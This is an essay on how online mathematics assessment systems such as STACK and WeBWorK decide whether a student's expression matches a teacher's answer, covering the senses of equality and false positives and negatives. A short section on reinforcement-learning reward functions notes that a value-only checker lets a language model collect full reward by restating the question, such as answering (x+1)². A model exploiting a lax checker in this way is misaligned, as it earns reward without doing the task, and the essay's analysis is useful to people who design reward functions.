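# Answer tests in computer-aided assessment of mathematics, and what they teach designers of reinforcement learning rewards

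## What answer tests are and where they came from

An answer test is the procedure an online assessment system uses to decide whether a student's mathematical expression meets a question's criterion. Universities have used such systems since the 1980s for homework, practice exercises and some examinations. The student types an expression, the software compares it with the criterion (usually a stored correct answer, called the teacher's answer), and the student gets a mark and often feedback. The comparison is difficult because people can write the same mathematical object in many ways, and a teacher cares about only some of the differences.

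Take the instruction "expand (x+1)²", with x² + 2x + 1 as the teacher's answer, and suppose three students respond:

- x² + 2x + 1
- x² + x + x + 1
- (x+1)²

These expressions are algebraically equivalent, meaning they have the same value wherever both are defined. A teacher would still mark them differently. The student who wrote x² + 2x + 1 gets full marks. The student who wrote x² + x + x + 1 has multiplied out the brackets but not collected the two x terms, which some teachers would accept and others would take off a mark for. The student who wrote (x+1)² has just copied the question, but software that checks only the value would give that student full marks too.

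The criterion for this question has two parts: the answer should be equivalent to the correct one, and it should have the appropriate form, such as factored or expanded. *Computer Aided Assessment of Mathematics Using STACK* (Sangwin, 2012) describes this pair as typical. STACK, a widely used open-source system that Sangwin designed, checks the two parts separately, with several tests for different senses of "equal" and others for form.

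STACK's *Answer tests*, a page of the system's documentation, gives the most explicit definition. A test takes the student's answer and the teacher's answer, plus any options, such as a numerical accuracy. Some tests also need the raw string the student typed. If a question asks for two decimal places, the final zero of 3.10 matters, but a computer algebra system (software that manipulates expressions symbolically) may discard it. The test returns any errors, a result, feedback for the student, and a note for the teacher's later reports. The result can be true, false or fail, where "fail" means the test itself broke down. The order of the two answers matters even for a symmetrical relation such as equality, because the feedback has to be about the student's expression.

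### The stages of automatic marking

The answer test is the third of four stages of marking, each of which can go wrong separately. The software first reads what the student typed, then checks that it is the kind of answer the question accepts, applies the answer test, and turns the result into marks.

Reading means turning a line of characters into a parse tree, the structure of operations and operands they represent. *Issues of partial credit in mathematical assessment by computer*, by Beevers, Wild and colleagues, gives the standard example of a student who means 1/(2x) but types 1/2x, which the software takes as half of x. No later test can correct this, because the test never receives the expression the student meant. The paper's remedy was an "Input Tool", a small window that displays the expression in ordinary notation as the student types, so the student can add the missing brackets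 before submitting.

Validation checks, before marking, that a response can be read and is of an allowed type. A response fails if it has an unbalanced bracket, or if it is a vector when the question asks for a number. Systems usually return such a response without deducting marks. In *Using Maple and the Web to Administer Mathematics Tests*, Kolokolnikov, Klai and Van den Bergh say their system AiM reports any syntax error or type mismatch immediately and without penalty. The front page of STACK's documentation lists the separation of validation from assessment among the system's main features. The reason is presumably that a student who leaves out a bracket has shown a weakness in typing, which the question was not meant to test.

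The author of a question partly decides where validation ends and testing begins. In WeBWorK, another long-lived system, authors can disable particular functions or operations in students' answers, according to its documentation, *MathObjects-based Answer Checkers*. One ready-made setting accepts numbers but no arithmetic, so students have to reduce an answer to a single number by hand. An answer that just copies out the question is therefore rejected before any comparison takes place. According to the same documentation, authors can also write their own checking routines, which WeBWorK runs only after it has parsed the response and confirmed that it is the right type.

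The system next tests the response, and then a policy that someone has chosen converts the result into marks. STACK does this with a potential response tree. *Student Behaviour and Engagement with Adaptive Exercises on a Thermodynamics Course* (Harjula, Havu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a binary decision tree in which each node runs one simple answer test, and the outcome adjusts the grade and selects the feedback. For "expand (x+1)²", the first node could check whether the response is equivalent to x² + 2x + 1 and give no marks if it is not, and a second could check whether the response is in expanded form. WeBWorK's checkers return a number between 0 and 1. In the commercial program that Beevers and colleagues built, a student who typed 0.5 where the examiner wanted 1/2 could receive 50% and a message about the format, and one who typed 1.414 for √2 could receive 75%. The examiner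 chose those percentages, so two examiners could award different marks for the same test results.

More elaborate questions use the tree to avoid comparing the student's answer directly with the teacher's. Sangwin describes one by Vesa Vuojamo of Aalto University in Finland, which asks for the polynomial that joins two pieces of a function smoothly. Although a single equivalence test could identify the only correct cubic, the question checks five properties: that the answer is a cubic, passes through each of two given points, and has the right slope at each end. A student who gets four of the five can find out which one is missing.

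### False negatives and false positives

A false negative is a correct answer that the system marks wrong. A false positive is a wrong or inadmissible answer that it marks right. A teacher can identify either error only after deciding what counts as a correct answer. If the question says "expand", full marks for (x+1)² are a false positive. Whether a zero for x² + x + x + 1 is a false negative depends on whether the teacher meant "expand" to include collecting like terms.

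Wild's doctoral thesis, *Computer Assessment in Mathematics* (1996), gives early examples of a false positive and a false negative. The program judged two expressions equivalent if their values agreed, within a tolerance, at randomly chosen inputs, and both errors resulted from the choice of interval for those inputs. In the false positive, the correct answer is 1/(1+x²) and the student answers 1. The program samples x between −0.1 and 0.1 with a tolerance of 1%. The relative error of the student's answer is x², which never exceeds 0.01 on that interval, so the program accepts it. In the false negative, the correct answer is x + 1 and the student enters the equivalent expression (x²−1)/(x−1). The program samples x between 1 and 2, but the student's expression divides by zero at x = 1, so a comparison at that point fails.

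How often such errors happen in use is harder to establish. In Sanchis's *specifying domain of function*, a thread on WeBWorK's forum, the developer Davide Cervone wrote that many of the complaints he investigated in which the system had rejected a correct answer were caused by numerical instability near a zero of the function, but he gave no count. Complaints are also a biased sample, because students have little reason to report a wrong answer that was marked correct, so false positives are probably more common than the forums suggest.

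### Multiple choice and the first systems

Sangwin traces computer marking back to a program, reported by Hollingsworth in 1960, that checked students' computer programs on punched cards. The obvious early method for marking algebra was to compare strings of characters, but it soon fails because an answer can be written in more ways than a question's author could store. Wild lists some of the ways to write 3/2 (as 1.5, or with a plus sign in front) and cos 2x (as cos²x − sin²x, or 1 − 2sin²x). Multiple choice avoids this problem because the software only has to record which option the student picked, which Wild considers a real advantage.

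The people who built the first answer tests thought the drawbacks of multiple choice outweighed its benefits. One objection was that students can guess. Negative marking offsets guessing on average, but Wild points out that letting students abstain introduces an element of gambling. Sangwin's more fundamental objection is that multiple choice changes the task. Solving an equation is different work from checking which of several values satisfies it. Similarly, a student asked to expand (x+1)² who sees four options can put x = 1 into each and look for the one that gives 4, without expanding anything. Multiple choice also cannot pose some tasks in their natural form. For example, Kolokolnikov and colleagues mention asking for a non-zero matrix whose square is the identity, a question with infinitely many correct answers.

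CALM (Computer Aided Learning in Mathematics) began at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh in 1985, for first-year students of science and engineering. Students typed an expression on one line, and CALM compared it with the correct answer by evaluating both at a number of points. Sangwin notes that the team had to write its own routine for evaluating expressions because no library offered one. According to the university's own account, hosted by the British higher-education body Advance HE, students spent on average twice as long on the tests as on worked examples and simulations. By December 1994 the group had used the same kind of marking in a formal examination for 80 engineering students. "It's not multiple choice," the project's leader, Cliff Beevers, told Times Higher Education in *Results at the press of a button* (1995).

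WeBWorK's developers built it out of frustration with an older homework system, CAPA, which they found so restrictive that a student could not enter 0 as an answer. The history on the WeBWorK project's wiki dates the idea to late 1995 and the work to 1996, at the University of Rochester in New York State. Michael Gage and Arnold Pizer report in *WeBWorK* that the first class, that autumn, had 29 students. Gage and Pizer wrote the function comparison themselves, "back in 1996 or so", as Pizer put it in the thread that Sanchis started. It runs in Perl, a general programming language, and compares two functions at a handful of points.

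The developers considered using a computer algebra system but decided against it. In an email to Sangwin, reproduced on the wiki, they explained that most of their trouble lay in handling the strings that students typed, and that Perl was better at this than any algebra package of the time. They also said they still found comparing expressions at four or five points more reliable than comparing them symbolically, but gave no figures.

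In AiM (Alice Interactive Mathematics), by contrast, Kolokolnikov and colleagues in Ghent and Brussels used the commercial computer algebra system Maple both to run the tests and to mark the answers. They described a trial in vector calculus in 2000. Passmore, Brookshaw and Butler call AiM the first system to use computer algebra in this way, but note that students had to know Maple's syntax and question authors had to be able to program. When Fiedorowicz (2003) pointed WeBWorK's forum to AiM in *Assessment in Mathematics*, Gage replied that the two systems had the same central device, code attached to each question that could carry out any check its author could write.

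Maplesoft, the company behind Maple, released its own product, Maple T.A., now called Möbius. Mathematicians at the University of Surrey described it as new in February 2003, in a review hosted by Advance HE. They had been using string-matching software that accepted only the forms an author had listed. They were impressed that Maple accepted alternatives because it compared the response with the correct answer. Maple T.A. did not always compare expressions symbolically, however. WeBWorK's developers remark in the same email that it often evaluates them at points too.

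STACK's early project page describes it as based heavily on AiM, with the free system Maxima in place of Maple. Chris S. (2005) logged a change on July 14 that shows "Answer tests" already in the menu of version 1.0. The named tests were a response to the work AiM required of question authors. Sangwin writes that a teacher using AiM in effect wrote a substantial piece of computer algebra code for each question. In STACK, the teacher instead picks a test for each property the answer should have, which also records what the question was meant to check.

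Numbas descends from CALM through i-assess, a commercial system based on it. Foster (2017), in *Why we invented Numbas*, says he installed CALM at Brunel University in 1991/2 and later chose i-assess for Newcastle University. He turned to an in-house system when i-assess proved awkward for more advanced questions. He had also looked at Maple T.A., but found the support and some of the functions disappointing. Numbas (2021) dates the first release to April 25, 2011. Graham and Lawson-Perfect (2016), in *Numbas*, explain that a test runs entirely in the student's browser, so Numbas compares answers with its own code instead of using an algebra system on a server. Foster writes that Numbas keeps CALM's basic design and methodology.

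These systems now mark work on a large scale. The WeBWorK project counted more than 1,300 institutions using its system in June 2020, and a year later Numbas had over 6,000 registered users of its question editor. Multiple choice is also still used. *Blended Mastery Learning in Mathematics* (Pelkola, Rasila and Sangwin, 2017) reports that at the Open University in Britain in 2015–16, about 15% of the questions used were STACK questions and 35% were multiple choice.

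### Reward functions

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Many models then go through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program called the reward function scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. For mathematics, the reward function can be quite short. Each training problem comes with a reference answer, which has the same role as the teacher's answer in an answer test. The function finds the final answer in the model's output, compares it with the reference answer, and typically returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not.

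Whoever writes that program has to decide what "match" means, just as the author of a STACK question does. If the reference is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a string comparison returns 0, which is a false negative, and training makes a correct solution less likely. If the problem is "expand (x+1)²" and the program compares only values, the model can get the full reward by answering (x+1)², and training makes that response more likely. A stricter program would reject that answer and might also reject x² + x + x + 1. Whether it should reject the second depends on what the designer wants the model to learn from the problem.

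## Different senses in which two answers can be equal

A question author who compares a student's answer with the teacher's has to choose which differences to ignore. STACK offers a range of equality tests for this, and STACK's *Equivalence answer tests* lists them in approximate order from strictest to loosest:

- CasEqual: the two answers have identical parse trees.
- EqualComAss: the two answers are the same apart from the order and grouping of terms in sums and products. The name is short for commutativity and associativity, the laws that allow reordering and regrouping.
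- EqualComAssRules: as EqualComAss, but the author can also allow particular simplifications, such as 1·x = x.
- AlgEquivNouns: the two answers are algebraically equivalent, but any operation marked as uncomputed, such as a derivative, stays as it is.
- AlgEquiv: the two answers are algebraically equivalent once the software has computed everything it can.
- SubstEquiv: the two answers are algebraically equivalent after some renaming of the variables.

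The table below gives the results of all six tests on eight pairs of answers. An asterisk marks a result inferred from the test's definition, and a dash marks one that the definition doesn't determine. The other results come from STACK's documentation and from lists that STACK generates automatically from its test suite (*CasEqual*, *AlgEquivNouns*, *SubstEquiv* and an older combined list, *Answer test results*). In the seventh pair, diff(x²,x) is the command to differentiate x², and the apostrophe in 'diff(x²,x) leaves the derivative uncomputed.

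| Student's answer / teacher's answer | CasEqual | EqualComAss | EqualComAssRules | AlgEquivNouns | AlgEquiv | SubstEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + x² / x² + x | no | yes* | yes* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| x + x / 2x | no | no | no* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| (x−1)² / x² − 2x + 1 | no | no* | no* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| 2² / 4 | no | no* | with the rule intPow* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| 0.5 / 1/2 | no | no* | no* | yes* | yes | yes* |
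| x^(1/2) / √x | no | no | with the rule sqrtRem* | yes* | yes | yes* |
| diff(x²,x) / 'diff(x²,x) | no* | – | – | no | yes* | yes* |
| X² + 1 / x² + 1 | no* | no* | no* | no* | no* | yes |

CasEqual rejects all eight pairs, including x + x² for x² + x, which hardly any teacher would mark wrong. Its results also depend on how Maxima, the computer algebra system inside STACK, stores an expression. One case in the test suite applies Maxima's integer check to −1 and compares the result with "true". CasEqual returns false, apparently because Maxima, with simplification off, stores −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, which the check doesn't count as an integer. STACK's documentation advises authors to test for an explicit mathematical property rather than use CasEqual.

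### How EqualComAss compares two answers

A computer algebra system usually simplifies an expression as soon as it reads it. If a student types x + x, the system turns it into 2x, and no later test can tell whether the student collected the terms. EqualComAss has to prevent this. According to STACK's *Rules-based answer tests*, it works roughly as follows:

1. STACK switches simplification off, so x + x remains a sum of two terms.
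2. STACK replaces addition and multiplication with "noun" versions, which represent the operation without carrying it out.
3. STACK rewrites minus signs and divisions as multiplications by a tag. It turns −x into UNARY_MINUS·x, and a/b into a·UNARY_RECIP(b), where UNARY_RECIP means "one over".
4. STACK removes brackets that only group terms within a sum or a product, and puts the terms into a fixed order.
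5. STACK compares the two parse trees and returns true only if they are identical.

The tags are there because subtraction and division don't commute (2 − 1 is not 1 − 2). But once the minus sign is attached to the 1, the software can reorder the terms. Both −1 + 2 and 2 − 1 become the sum of 2 and UNARY_MINUS·1, so the test treats them as equal. In the same way, (ab)/c and a(b/c) both become a·b·UNARY_RECIP(c).

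For "expand (x+1)²", where the teacher's answer is x² + 2x + 1, EqualComAss accepts 2x + x² + 1 but rejects x² + x + x + 1. The accepted answer only reorders the teacher's terms, but reordering can't turn x + x into 2x. The tree for x + x has an addition at the top with two copies of x below it, while the tree for 2x has a multiplication at the top with 2 and x below it.

EqualComAss also treats 2²·3 and 2·2·3 as different, although both equal 12. The tree for 2²·3 is a product of a power and the number 3, while the tree for 2·2·3 is a product of three numbers, and the test has no law of indices to connect them. If a question asks for the prime factors of 12 without asking for powers, and the teacher's answer is 2²·3, a student who writes 2·2·3 gets a false negative.

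The test is also useful for sets, because it accepts {2,1} for {1,2} but not {4} for {4,4}. Some teachers want students to list a repeated root of an equation twice, and simplification would delete the second copy before the comparison. STACK's documentation therefore advises these teachers to switch simplification off and count the student's answers with EqualComAss. A teacher who wants only the number of different solutions needs simplification left on.

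EqualComAss detects some differences that few teachers care about. Suppose the teacher's answer is sin(3x)/2 and the student types 1/2·sin(3x). The student's answer becomes 1·UNARY_RECIP(2)·sin(3x), which has an extra factor of 1, so the test rejects it. In *STACK*, a thread on the forum of the learning platform Moodle, Kreh wanted EqualComAss to accept x⁻⁶ for 1/x⁶ and √x for x^(1/2) without his having to store both versions of each answer. Sangwin replied that STACK had no way at the time to build a test from a chosen subset of the rules of algebra, though he could see why one would be useful.

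### Adding rules one at a time

STACK gained such a test, EqualComAssRules, in April 2021. The question author supplies a list of named rules. For example, zeroAdd replaces 0 + x with x, oneMul replaces 1·x with x, and intAdd adds two integers. Each rule has a small function that checks whether the rule applies at the top level of an expression. According to STACK's current documentation, *Rule-based answer tests*, the check for oneMul succeeds on 1·x but fails on 2 + (1·x), because the product is one level down.

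The test first converts both answers to the tagged form that EqualComAss uses. It then applies the chosen rules in turn, repeatedly, until neither answer changes, and compares the resulting trees. In the sine example above, oneMul removes the extra factor of 1, so the two answers match.

This procedure is only safe if it always stops. If an author could choose one rule that expands x(y + z) into xy + xz and another that factors it back, the software would alternate between the two forms forever. STACK's developers prevent this by making every rule run in one direction only and designing the rules to shorten the expression each time, which can't go on indefinitely. They left out expansion for this reason, and the laws of indices because these easily lead to mathematical errors. The rule intFac is an exception, because it factors an integer and so makes the expression longer. STACK lists it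 as incompatible with intMul, which multiplies integers. With both switched on, 6 would keep changing to 2·3 and back.

STACK's own example is a question that asks for the prime factors of 1617. The teacher's answer is 3¹·7²·11¹, and a student answers 2⁰·3¹·5⁰·7²·11¹. This is correct, if eccentric, because 2⁰ and 5⁰ are both 1. An author who wants to accept it can choose three rules: zPow (x⁰ becomes 1), idPow (x¹ becomes x) and oneMul. The student's answer then changes as follows:

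- zPow gives 1·3¹·1·7²·11¹.
- idPow gives 1·3·1·7²·11.
- oneMul gives 3·7²·11.

idPow alone reduces the teacher's answer to 3·7²·11, so the two answers match. If the author had chosen only idPow, a student could have left out the exponents of 1, but the test would have rejected the eccentric answer because 2⁰ and 5⁰ would have remained in it. With any of these choices, the test still rejects 1617, because none of the three rules multiplies integers.

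The rules don't cover everything an author might want, though. None of them collects like terms, so no selection makes x + x equal to 2x. An author also seems unable to accept 2·2·3 for 2²·3 without also accepting 12, because matching them requires intPow and intMul, which together multiply everything out. The rule sqrtRem handles the square root in Kreh's two requests, but the other request, treating x⁻⁶ and 1/x⁶ as equal, would need a law of indices.

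The rules can also produce mathematical errors. The rule zeroPow replaces 0ˣ with 0, provided that x is not zero. If a student's answer contains 0^(1−1), the exponent equals zero, so the expression is 0⁰, which is usually left undefined. But because simplification is off, the software doesn't evaluate 1−1 to 0, so it applies the rule and gets 0. If the teacher's answer is 0, the result is a false positive. STACK's developers mention this example and state that they don't guarantee that the simplification is correct. Few students will type 0^(1−1), so the practical risk is probably small. However, a conditional rule is only as reliable as the check of its condition, and this check depends on how the exponent is written rather than on its value.

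This example shows one way in which STACK's ordering of its tests is only approximate. In an exact ordering, each test would accept everything that the stricter ones accept, so EqualComAssRules could never accept an answer that differs in value from the teacher's. The current version also lets authors switch commutativity off, which makes EqualComAssRules stricter than EqualComAss in that respect.

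### Uncomputed operations and renamed variables

AlgEquiv first evaluates whatever it can, then simplifies the difference between the two answers and checks whether the result is zero. The evaluation step causes trouble in questions about differential equations. Maxima treats y as independent of x unless the dependence is declared, so it evaluates dy/dx to 0. Under AlgEquiv the equation dy/dx + y = 1 should therefore reduce to y = 1, and a student who typed only y = 1 would be marked right.

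AlgEquivNouns avoids this by not evaluating operations in noun form, which is marked by the apostrophe in 'diff. In STACK's test results, it treats diff(y,x) as equal to 0 but 'diff(y,x) as different from 0. It also rejects an uncomputed integral of s² from 0 to t when the teacher's answer is t³/3. However, it still evaluates the noun forms of logical operations such as "and". STACK's developers write that the need to evaluate some nouns but not others led them to the rule-based tests.

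SubstEquiv is for questions in which the student chooses the letters. Suppose a question asks for the general solution of a differential equation, and the teacher's answer is P·cos(x) + Q·sin(x), where P and Q are arbitrary constants. A student who writes A·cos(x) + B·sin(x) is equally right. SubstEquiv tries every way of matching the student's variables with the teacher's and applies AlgEquiv to each. If one passes, SubstEquiv returns true and shows the student the substitution it used.

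The number of possible matchings grows as the factorial of the number of variables. Four variables have 24 matchings and five have 120, and each one may require a full run of AlgEquiv, so STACK limits the test to four variables. Question authors can fix some variables so that the test doesn't try to rename them, and STACK removes these before it compares anything. In the published results, the test handles an answer with five variables, made up of four constants and a fixed x.

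Fixing variables also prevents false positives. In STACK's test results, SubstEquiv accepts {x = 1, y = 2} when the teacher's answer is {x = 2, y = 1}, because swapping x and y turns one into the other. If x and y are the unknowns in a pair of simultaneous equations, the student has both values wrong. The test also accepts A·cos(t) + B·sin(t) for P·cos(x) + Q·sin(x), but rejects it once the teacher fixes x.

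### Could one relation be enough?

Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2009), in *A comparison of equality in computer algebra and correctness in mathematical pedagogy*, argue that the equality built into a computer algebra system is the wrong tool for marking if used on its own. Their main example is the question "differentiate sin²2x", to which the expected answer is 4·sin 2x·cos 2x. They list several responses with the marks a human might give:

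- A student who copies out the question, with the derivative sign still in it, gets nothing, although the expression is equal to the correct answer.
- A student who writes 2 × 2·sin 2x·cos 2x gets 0.8, because the arithmetic is unfinished.
- A student who writes 2·sin 4x is right, but the software will only recognise this if someone has told it to use the relevant trigonometric identity.

They conclude from examples like these that a system's built-in equality has four faults. It is too strong because it accepts the restated question, too weak because it may miss 2·sin 4x, too coarse because it can't give a score of 0.8, and too inflexible because the rules a student may leave unused change during a course.

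Their remedy sorts the rules of algebra into three classes for each kind of question. "Underlying" rules, such as a + b = b + a, don't affect the mark. "Venial" rules are ones the student should have applied but that aren't the point of the exercise, such as finishing the arithmetic. "Fatal" rules are the point of the exercise, which for this question means the rules of differentiation. The software then finds the smallest set of rules that makes the student's answer equal to the teacher's. If that set contains only underlying rules, the student gets full marks. If it also contains venial rules, the student gets 0.8. If it contains fatal rules, the student gets 0 and a message to do the differentiation.

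For "expand (x+1)²", Bradford and colleagues class failing to collect like terms as a venial error and failing to multiply out as a fatal one. If the teacher's answer is x² + 2x + 1, then 2x + x² + 1 gets full marks, x² + x + x + 1 gets 0.8 and (x+1)² gets 0.

No single equality relation can serve a whole course. A question on collecting like terms has to treat x + x and 2x as different, while a later question on calculus may have to treat them as the same. One relation is also not enough for any question with partial marks. A relation gives only "equal" or "not equal", so comparing an answer with x² + 2x + 1 under one relation can't produce the three marks 0, 0.8 and 1.

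The claim is weaker for a single question marked simply right or wrong. If the teacher wants the terms collected, EqualComAss on its own marks all the versions of "expand (x+1)²" correctly. But if the teacher would also accept x² + x + x + 1, none of the six tests works with x² + 2x + 1 as the only stored answer. EqualComAss rejects x² + x + x + 1, no available rule collects the terms, and AlgEquiv also accepts the unexpanded (x+1)². The teacher has to combine AlgEquiv with a separate check that the answer is expanded.

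Even a very loose relation can be too strict, as another of the paper's examples shows. Students have to write an equation for a rectangle that is 8 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 33 cm². One student calls the width x and writes x(x + 8) = 33, and another calls the length l and writes l(l − 8) = 33. Both are right, but SubstEquiv, which looks like the obvious test, can't match them by renaming the variable, because the width equation has solutions 3 and −11 and the length equation has solutions 11 and −3. The question's author would have to store both equations.

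STACK's *Equivalence assessment* describes a test, EquivFirst, that combines two relations to mark a student's working line by line. The test uses algebraic equivalence to check that all the lines agree with each other, and EqualComAss to check that the first line matches the teacher's. If it used only algebraic equivalence, a student could begin at a later line of the argument.

In a second paper under the same title, Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin (2010) add that the class of a rule depends on what the teacher is trying to teach. If a question asks students to solve a set of linear equations, an answer left as M⁻¹v gets nothing when the teacher counts inverting a matrix as fatal, but is partly correct when the teacher counts it as venial. Even the order of terms can matter, since a power series with its terms out of order is usually unacceptable. These are convincing reasons to let teachers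 choose the class of each rule, but both papers argue from worked examples and don't measure how often the choice would change a student's mark.

### The case for one loose default

There is a good case for making AlgEquiv the default and using the stricter tests sparingly. It is already the most commonly used equality test, according to STACK's documentation.

One argument for it is that it causes fewer false negatives. In the first six rows of the table, the student's answer has the correct value. AlgEquiv accepts all six answers, while EqualComAss accepts only one. If the question was about the value, the five rejections are false negatives, including the rejection of 0.5 for 1/2. The finer scheme of Bradford and colleagues has the same weakness. In their own example, it first marks 2·sin 4x wrong because their list of rules doesn't include the trigonometric identity, which they then have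 to add.

Correct answers can also differ for reasons unrelated to the student's understanding. Tonisson (2013), in *Students' Comparison of Their Trigonometric Answers with the Answers of a Computer*, asked pairs of first-year students in Estonia to solve equations by hand and then compare their answers with a computer algebra system's. For sin(4x + 2) = √3/2, WolframAlpha gave two separate families of solutions, whereas most students wrote a single formula containing (−1)ⁿ, as Estonian textbooks do. Eleven of the 17 pairs had an answer equivalent to the computer's. A strict test against the computer's answer would have rejected the ones written in the textbook form.

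These students also could not have been relied on to complain if a correct answer was marked wrong. Of the eleven pairs, only four recognised that the two answers were equivalent, five thought they were different, and the opinion of the other two was unclear. A typical class would probably do better, because the stronger students had been excused from this course, but a student who sees a correct answer in an unfamiliar form marked "incorrect" may still believe the mark.

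The other argument for a loose default is that it makes less work for authors. With AlgEquiv an author stores one answer and chooses no rules, whereas an author who uses EqualComAss has to anticipate the harmless variations, as Kreh found. An earlier version of STACK's documentation lists 24 rules for EqualComAssRules, and sorting them into three classes for every type of question would be tedious. STACK reduces the work by letting authors switch on a group of rules with a single name. Bradford and colleagues acknowledge in their second paper that an interface for assigning rules to classes is a more serious problem than the computer's running time. They also call WeBWorK's method of comparing values at random points, which ignores form, "unreasonably effective" for much of calculus and the courses before it.

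However, a loose default gives full marks to the student who copies out (x+1)². Bradford and colleagues think marking a wrong answer right is among the most damaging errors in teaching, but they also think a few correct answers marked wrong can destroy a class's confidence in the system. Which error matters more depends on the question, and the wording often makes this clear. If the instruction is "expand", "factor" or "simplify", the form is part of the task and the question writer should add a stricter test. If the question asks for the area of a triangle, AlgEquiv is probably enough.

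A question's wording does not always show which sense of equality it needs. "Differentiate sin²2x" doesn't mention a form, but AlgEquiv would accept an answer that only restates the question using the derivative command. The question's author can prevent this by forbidding that command in students' input, or by using AlgEquivNouns, provided that the student's derivative reaches the test unevaluated.

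## Testing equivalence with a computer algebra system

AlgEquiv, STACK's test for algebraic equivalence, subtracts one answer from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. If the teacher's answer is x² + 2x + 1 and the student types (x+1)², the difference simplifies to 0 and the test returns true. If the student types x² + 2x + 2, the difference is 1 and the test returns false. According to STACK's documentation, AlgEquiv always simplifies both answers fully, even if the author has switched simplification off for the question.

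Because the calculation is exact, the test can detect very small errors. STACK's list of test results for AlgEquiv includes a polynomial of degree 13 whose constant term is −2,680,000,000. AlgEquiv returns true when it compares this polynomial with its factored form, 512(2x+5)⁷(5x−1)⁵(70x+67). If the constant term changes to −2,680,000,001, AlgEquiv returns false.

Subtraction only makes sense for expressions, so AlgEquiv uses other procedures for other kinds of answer. For sets, Maxima rewrites each element in a standard form and compares the resulting strings, which is a weaker test. AlgEquiv accepts (a−x)^6000 for (x−a)^6000 when they are plain expressions, but rejects the same pair when each is the only element of a set. It also rejects {−√2/√3} for {−2/√6}, although the two numbers are equal. Question authors can fix the second case by first applying radcan, a Maxima command that simplifies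 roots, to both sets. STACK's developers don't apply radcan automatically because it would also expand (x−a)^6000 into 6,001 terms.

For inequalities, AlgEquiv compares the sets of real numbers that satisfy them. This comparison ignores the variable's name, which can cause a false positive. In the test results, a > 1 passes as an answer to x > 1. According to STACK's documentation, authors who care about the name should use a test of how the answer is written.

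### Factoring instead of expanding

To check whether two expressions are equivalent, AlgEquiv tries to factor their difference and then checks whether any of the factors is zero. The obvious method for polynomials is to multiply everything out and collect terms, but AlgEquiv avoids this because large powers produce too many terms. For example, if the teacher's answer is x and the student types x·sin²x + x·cos²x, the difference factors into x(sin²x + cos²x − 1), and the expression in brackets is zero because sin²x + cos²x = 1.

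Factoring can also make an expression longer. The polynomial x^105 − 1 has two terms, but it splits into eight factors, the largest of degree 48. The same problem affects trigonometric expansion, which Maxima's manual describes as rewriting the sines and cosines of sums and multiples of angles. Expanding sin 2x into 2·sin x·cos x often helps to show that two answers are equal, but expanding sin 100k produces a very long expression. If the calculation takes too long, STACK stops it.

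Authors can prevent these timeouts by setting algebraic_equivalence_factorp to false, which turns off factoring, or algebraic_equivalence_trigexpandp to false, which turns off trigonometric expansion. Either change weakens the test. For example, AlgEquiv accepts the cube root of (x+3)²(x+3) and the cube root of (x+3)(x²+6x+9) as equivalent, a pair listed in the test suite under "Need to factor internally". With factoring off, it would presumably not detect that x² + 6x + 9 is (x+3)². With trigonometric expansion off, it might reject cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y as equivalent to cos(x+y).

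An author who uses these switches therefore risks replacing a timeout with a false negative. This may be worse, because a timeout shows that something went wrong, while a false negative looks the same as a correctly rejected answer. The switches make most sense when a question involves large exponents and its correct answers can take only a few forms, since the author can test each form in advance.

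### What true and false mean

If the difference simplifies to zero, Maxima has in effect proved that the two answers are equal, provided the rules it used are valid for the problem. If the difference doesn't simplify to zero, the answers may be different, or Maxima may have run out of rules that apply. AlgEquiv returns false in both cases.

Better programming can't remove this problem completely, because no general procedure can decide for every pair of expressions whether they are equal.

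For some types of expression, however, "false" is conclusive. The Maxima mailing-list message *checking identities* explains that the command ratsimp always reduces a rational function to 0 if it equals zero. A rational function uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and whole-number powers, so this covers "expand (x+1)²" and much of school algebra. But ratsimp multiplies out powers, so an expression such as (x−y)^500 may be slow to simplify or use up the available memory.

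Expressions with roots or trigonometric functions have a weaker guarantee. According to the same message, Maxima's usual simplification commands never give incorrect results for these, but they don't always reduce an expression that equals zero to 0. Whether a result is correct also depends on what values the variables can take. STACK's test results show that AlgEquiv accepts √(k/m)·√(m/k) as equal to 1. If k = 1 and m = −1, both roots are √(−1), and their product is −1. Treating the expression as 1 is right for a physics question in which k and m are positive, but it can be wrong in a course on complex numbers.

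A numerical check can help when Maxima stops early, and STACK's documentation recommends one as a supplement when the answer is a number. If the two values clearly differ, the answers are unequal, but agreement to many decimal places is only strong evidence that they are equal. Proving equality requires a theorem that any expression of that type below a certain size must be exactly zero, as the computer scientist Fateman (2013) points out in *How robust/accurate is 'floor()' in Maxima?*.

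### The ratio test for equations

To compare two equations, AlgEquiv checks whether one is a multiple of the other. Suppose the teacher's answer is y = 0.5 − x and the student types 2x + 2y = 1. The test works as follows:

1. It moves everything to one side, which gives 2x + 2y − 1 for the student and x + y − 0.5 for the teacher.
2. It simplifies both expressions and, if either is a fraction, keeps only the numerator.
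3. It divides one by the other and simplifies the ratio, which in this case is 2.
4. It returns true because the ratio is a number.

If the ratio is a number, all the factors containing variables have cancelled, so both equations have the same roots with the same multiplicities. The test doesn't have to solve either equation, which would often be much harder.

The equations (x−2)² = 0 and x = 2 have the same solution, but AlgEquiv treats them as different because the ratio of (x−2)² to x − 2 is x − 2, which isn't a number. The root 2 occurs twice in the first equation and once in the second. If a question asks students to solve (x−2)² = 0 and its author stores that equation as the teacher's answer, a student who types x = 2 gets a false negative.

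One case in the test results uses two quadratics, one with roots 4 and 55/4 and the other with roots 4 and 5/2. AlgEquiv doesn't accept the statement that one or the other equals zero as equivalent to "x = 5/2 or x = 4 or x = 55/4" unless the list contains x = 4 twice. Few students would write the same solution twice, so a question author who only wants the distinct solutions should ask for a set.

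The strictness is useful when students lose a solution. A student who cancels a from ax = ay and writes x = y has forgotten that a could be zero. AlgEquiv rejects the answer because it treats ax = ay as equivalent to "a = 0 or x = y".

The ratio test can also reject an equation that has exactly the right roots. AlgEquiv treats s²·e^(st) = 0 and s² = 0 as different because their ratio is e^(st), which isn't a number. But e^(st) is never zero, so the extra factor adds no solutions. This false negative could plausibly occur in a course on differential equations, where students often divide by an exponential.

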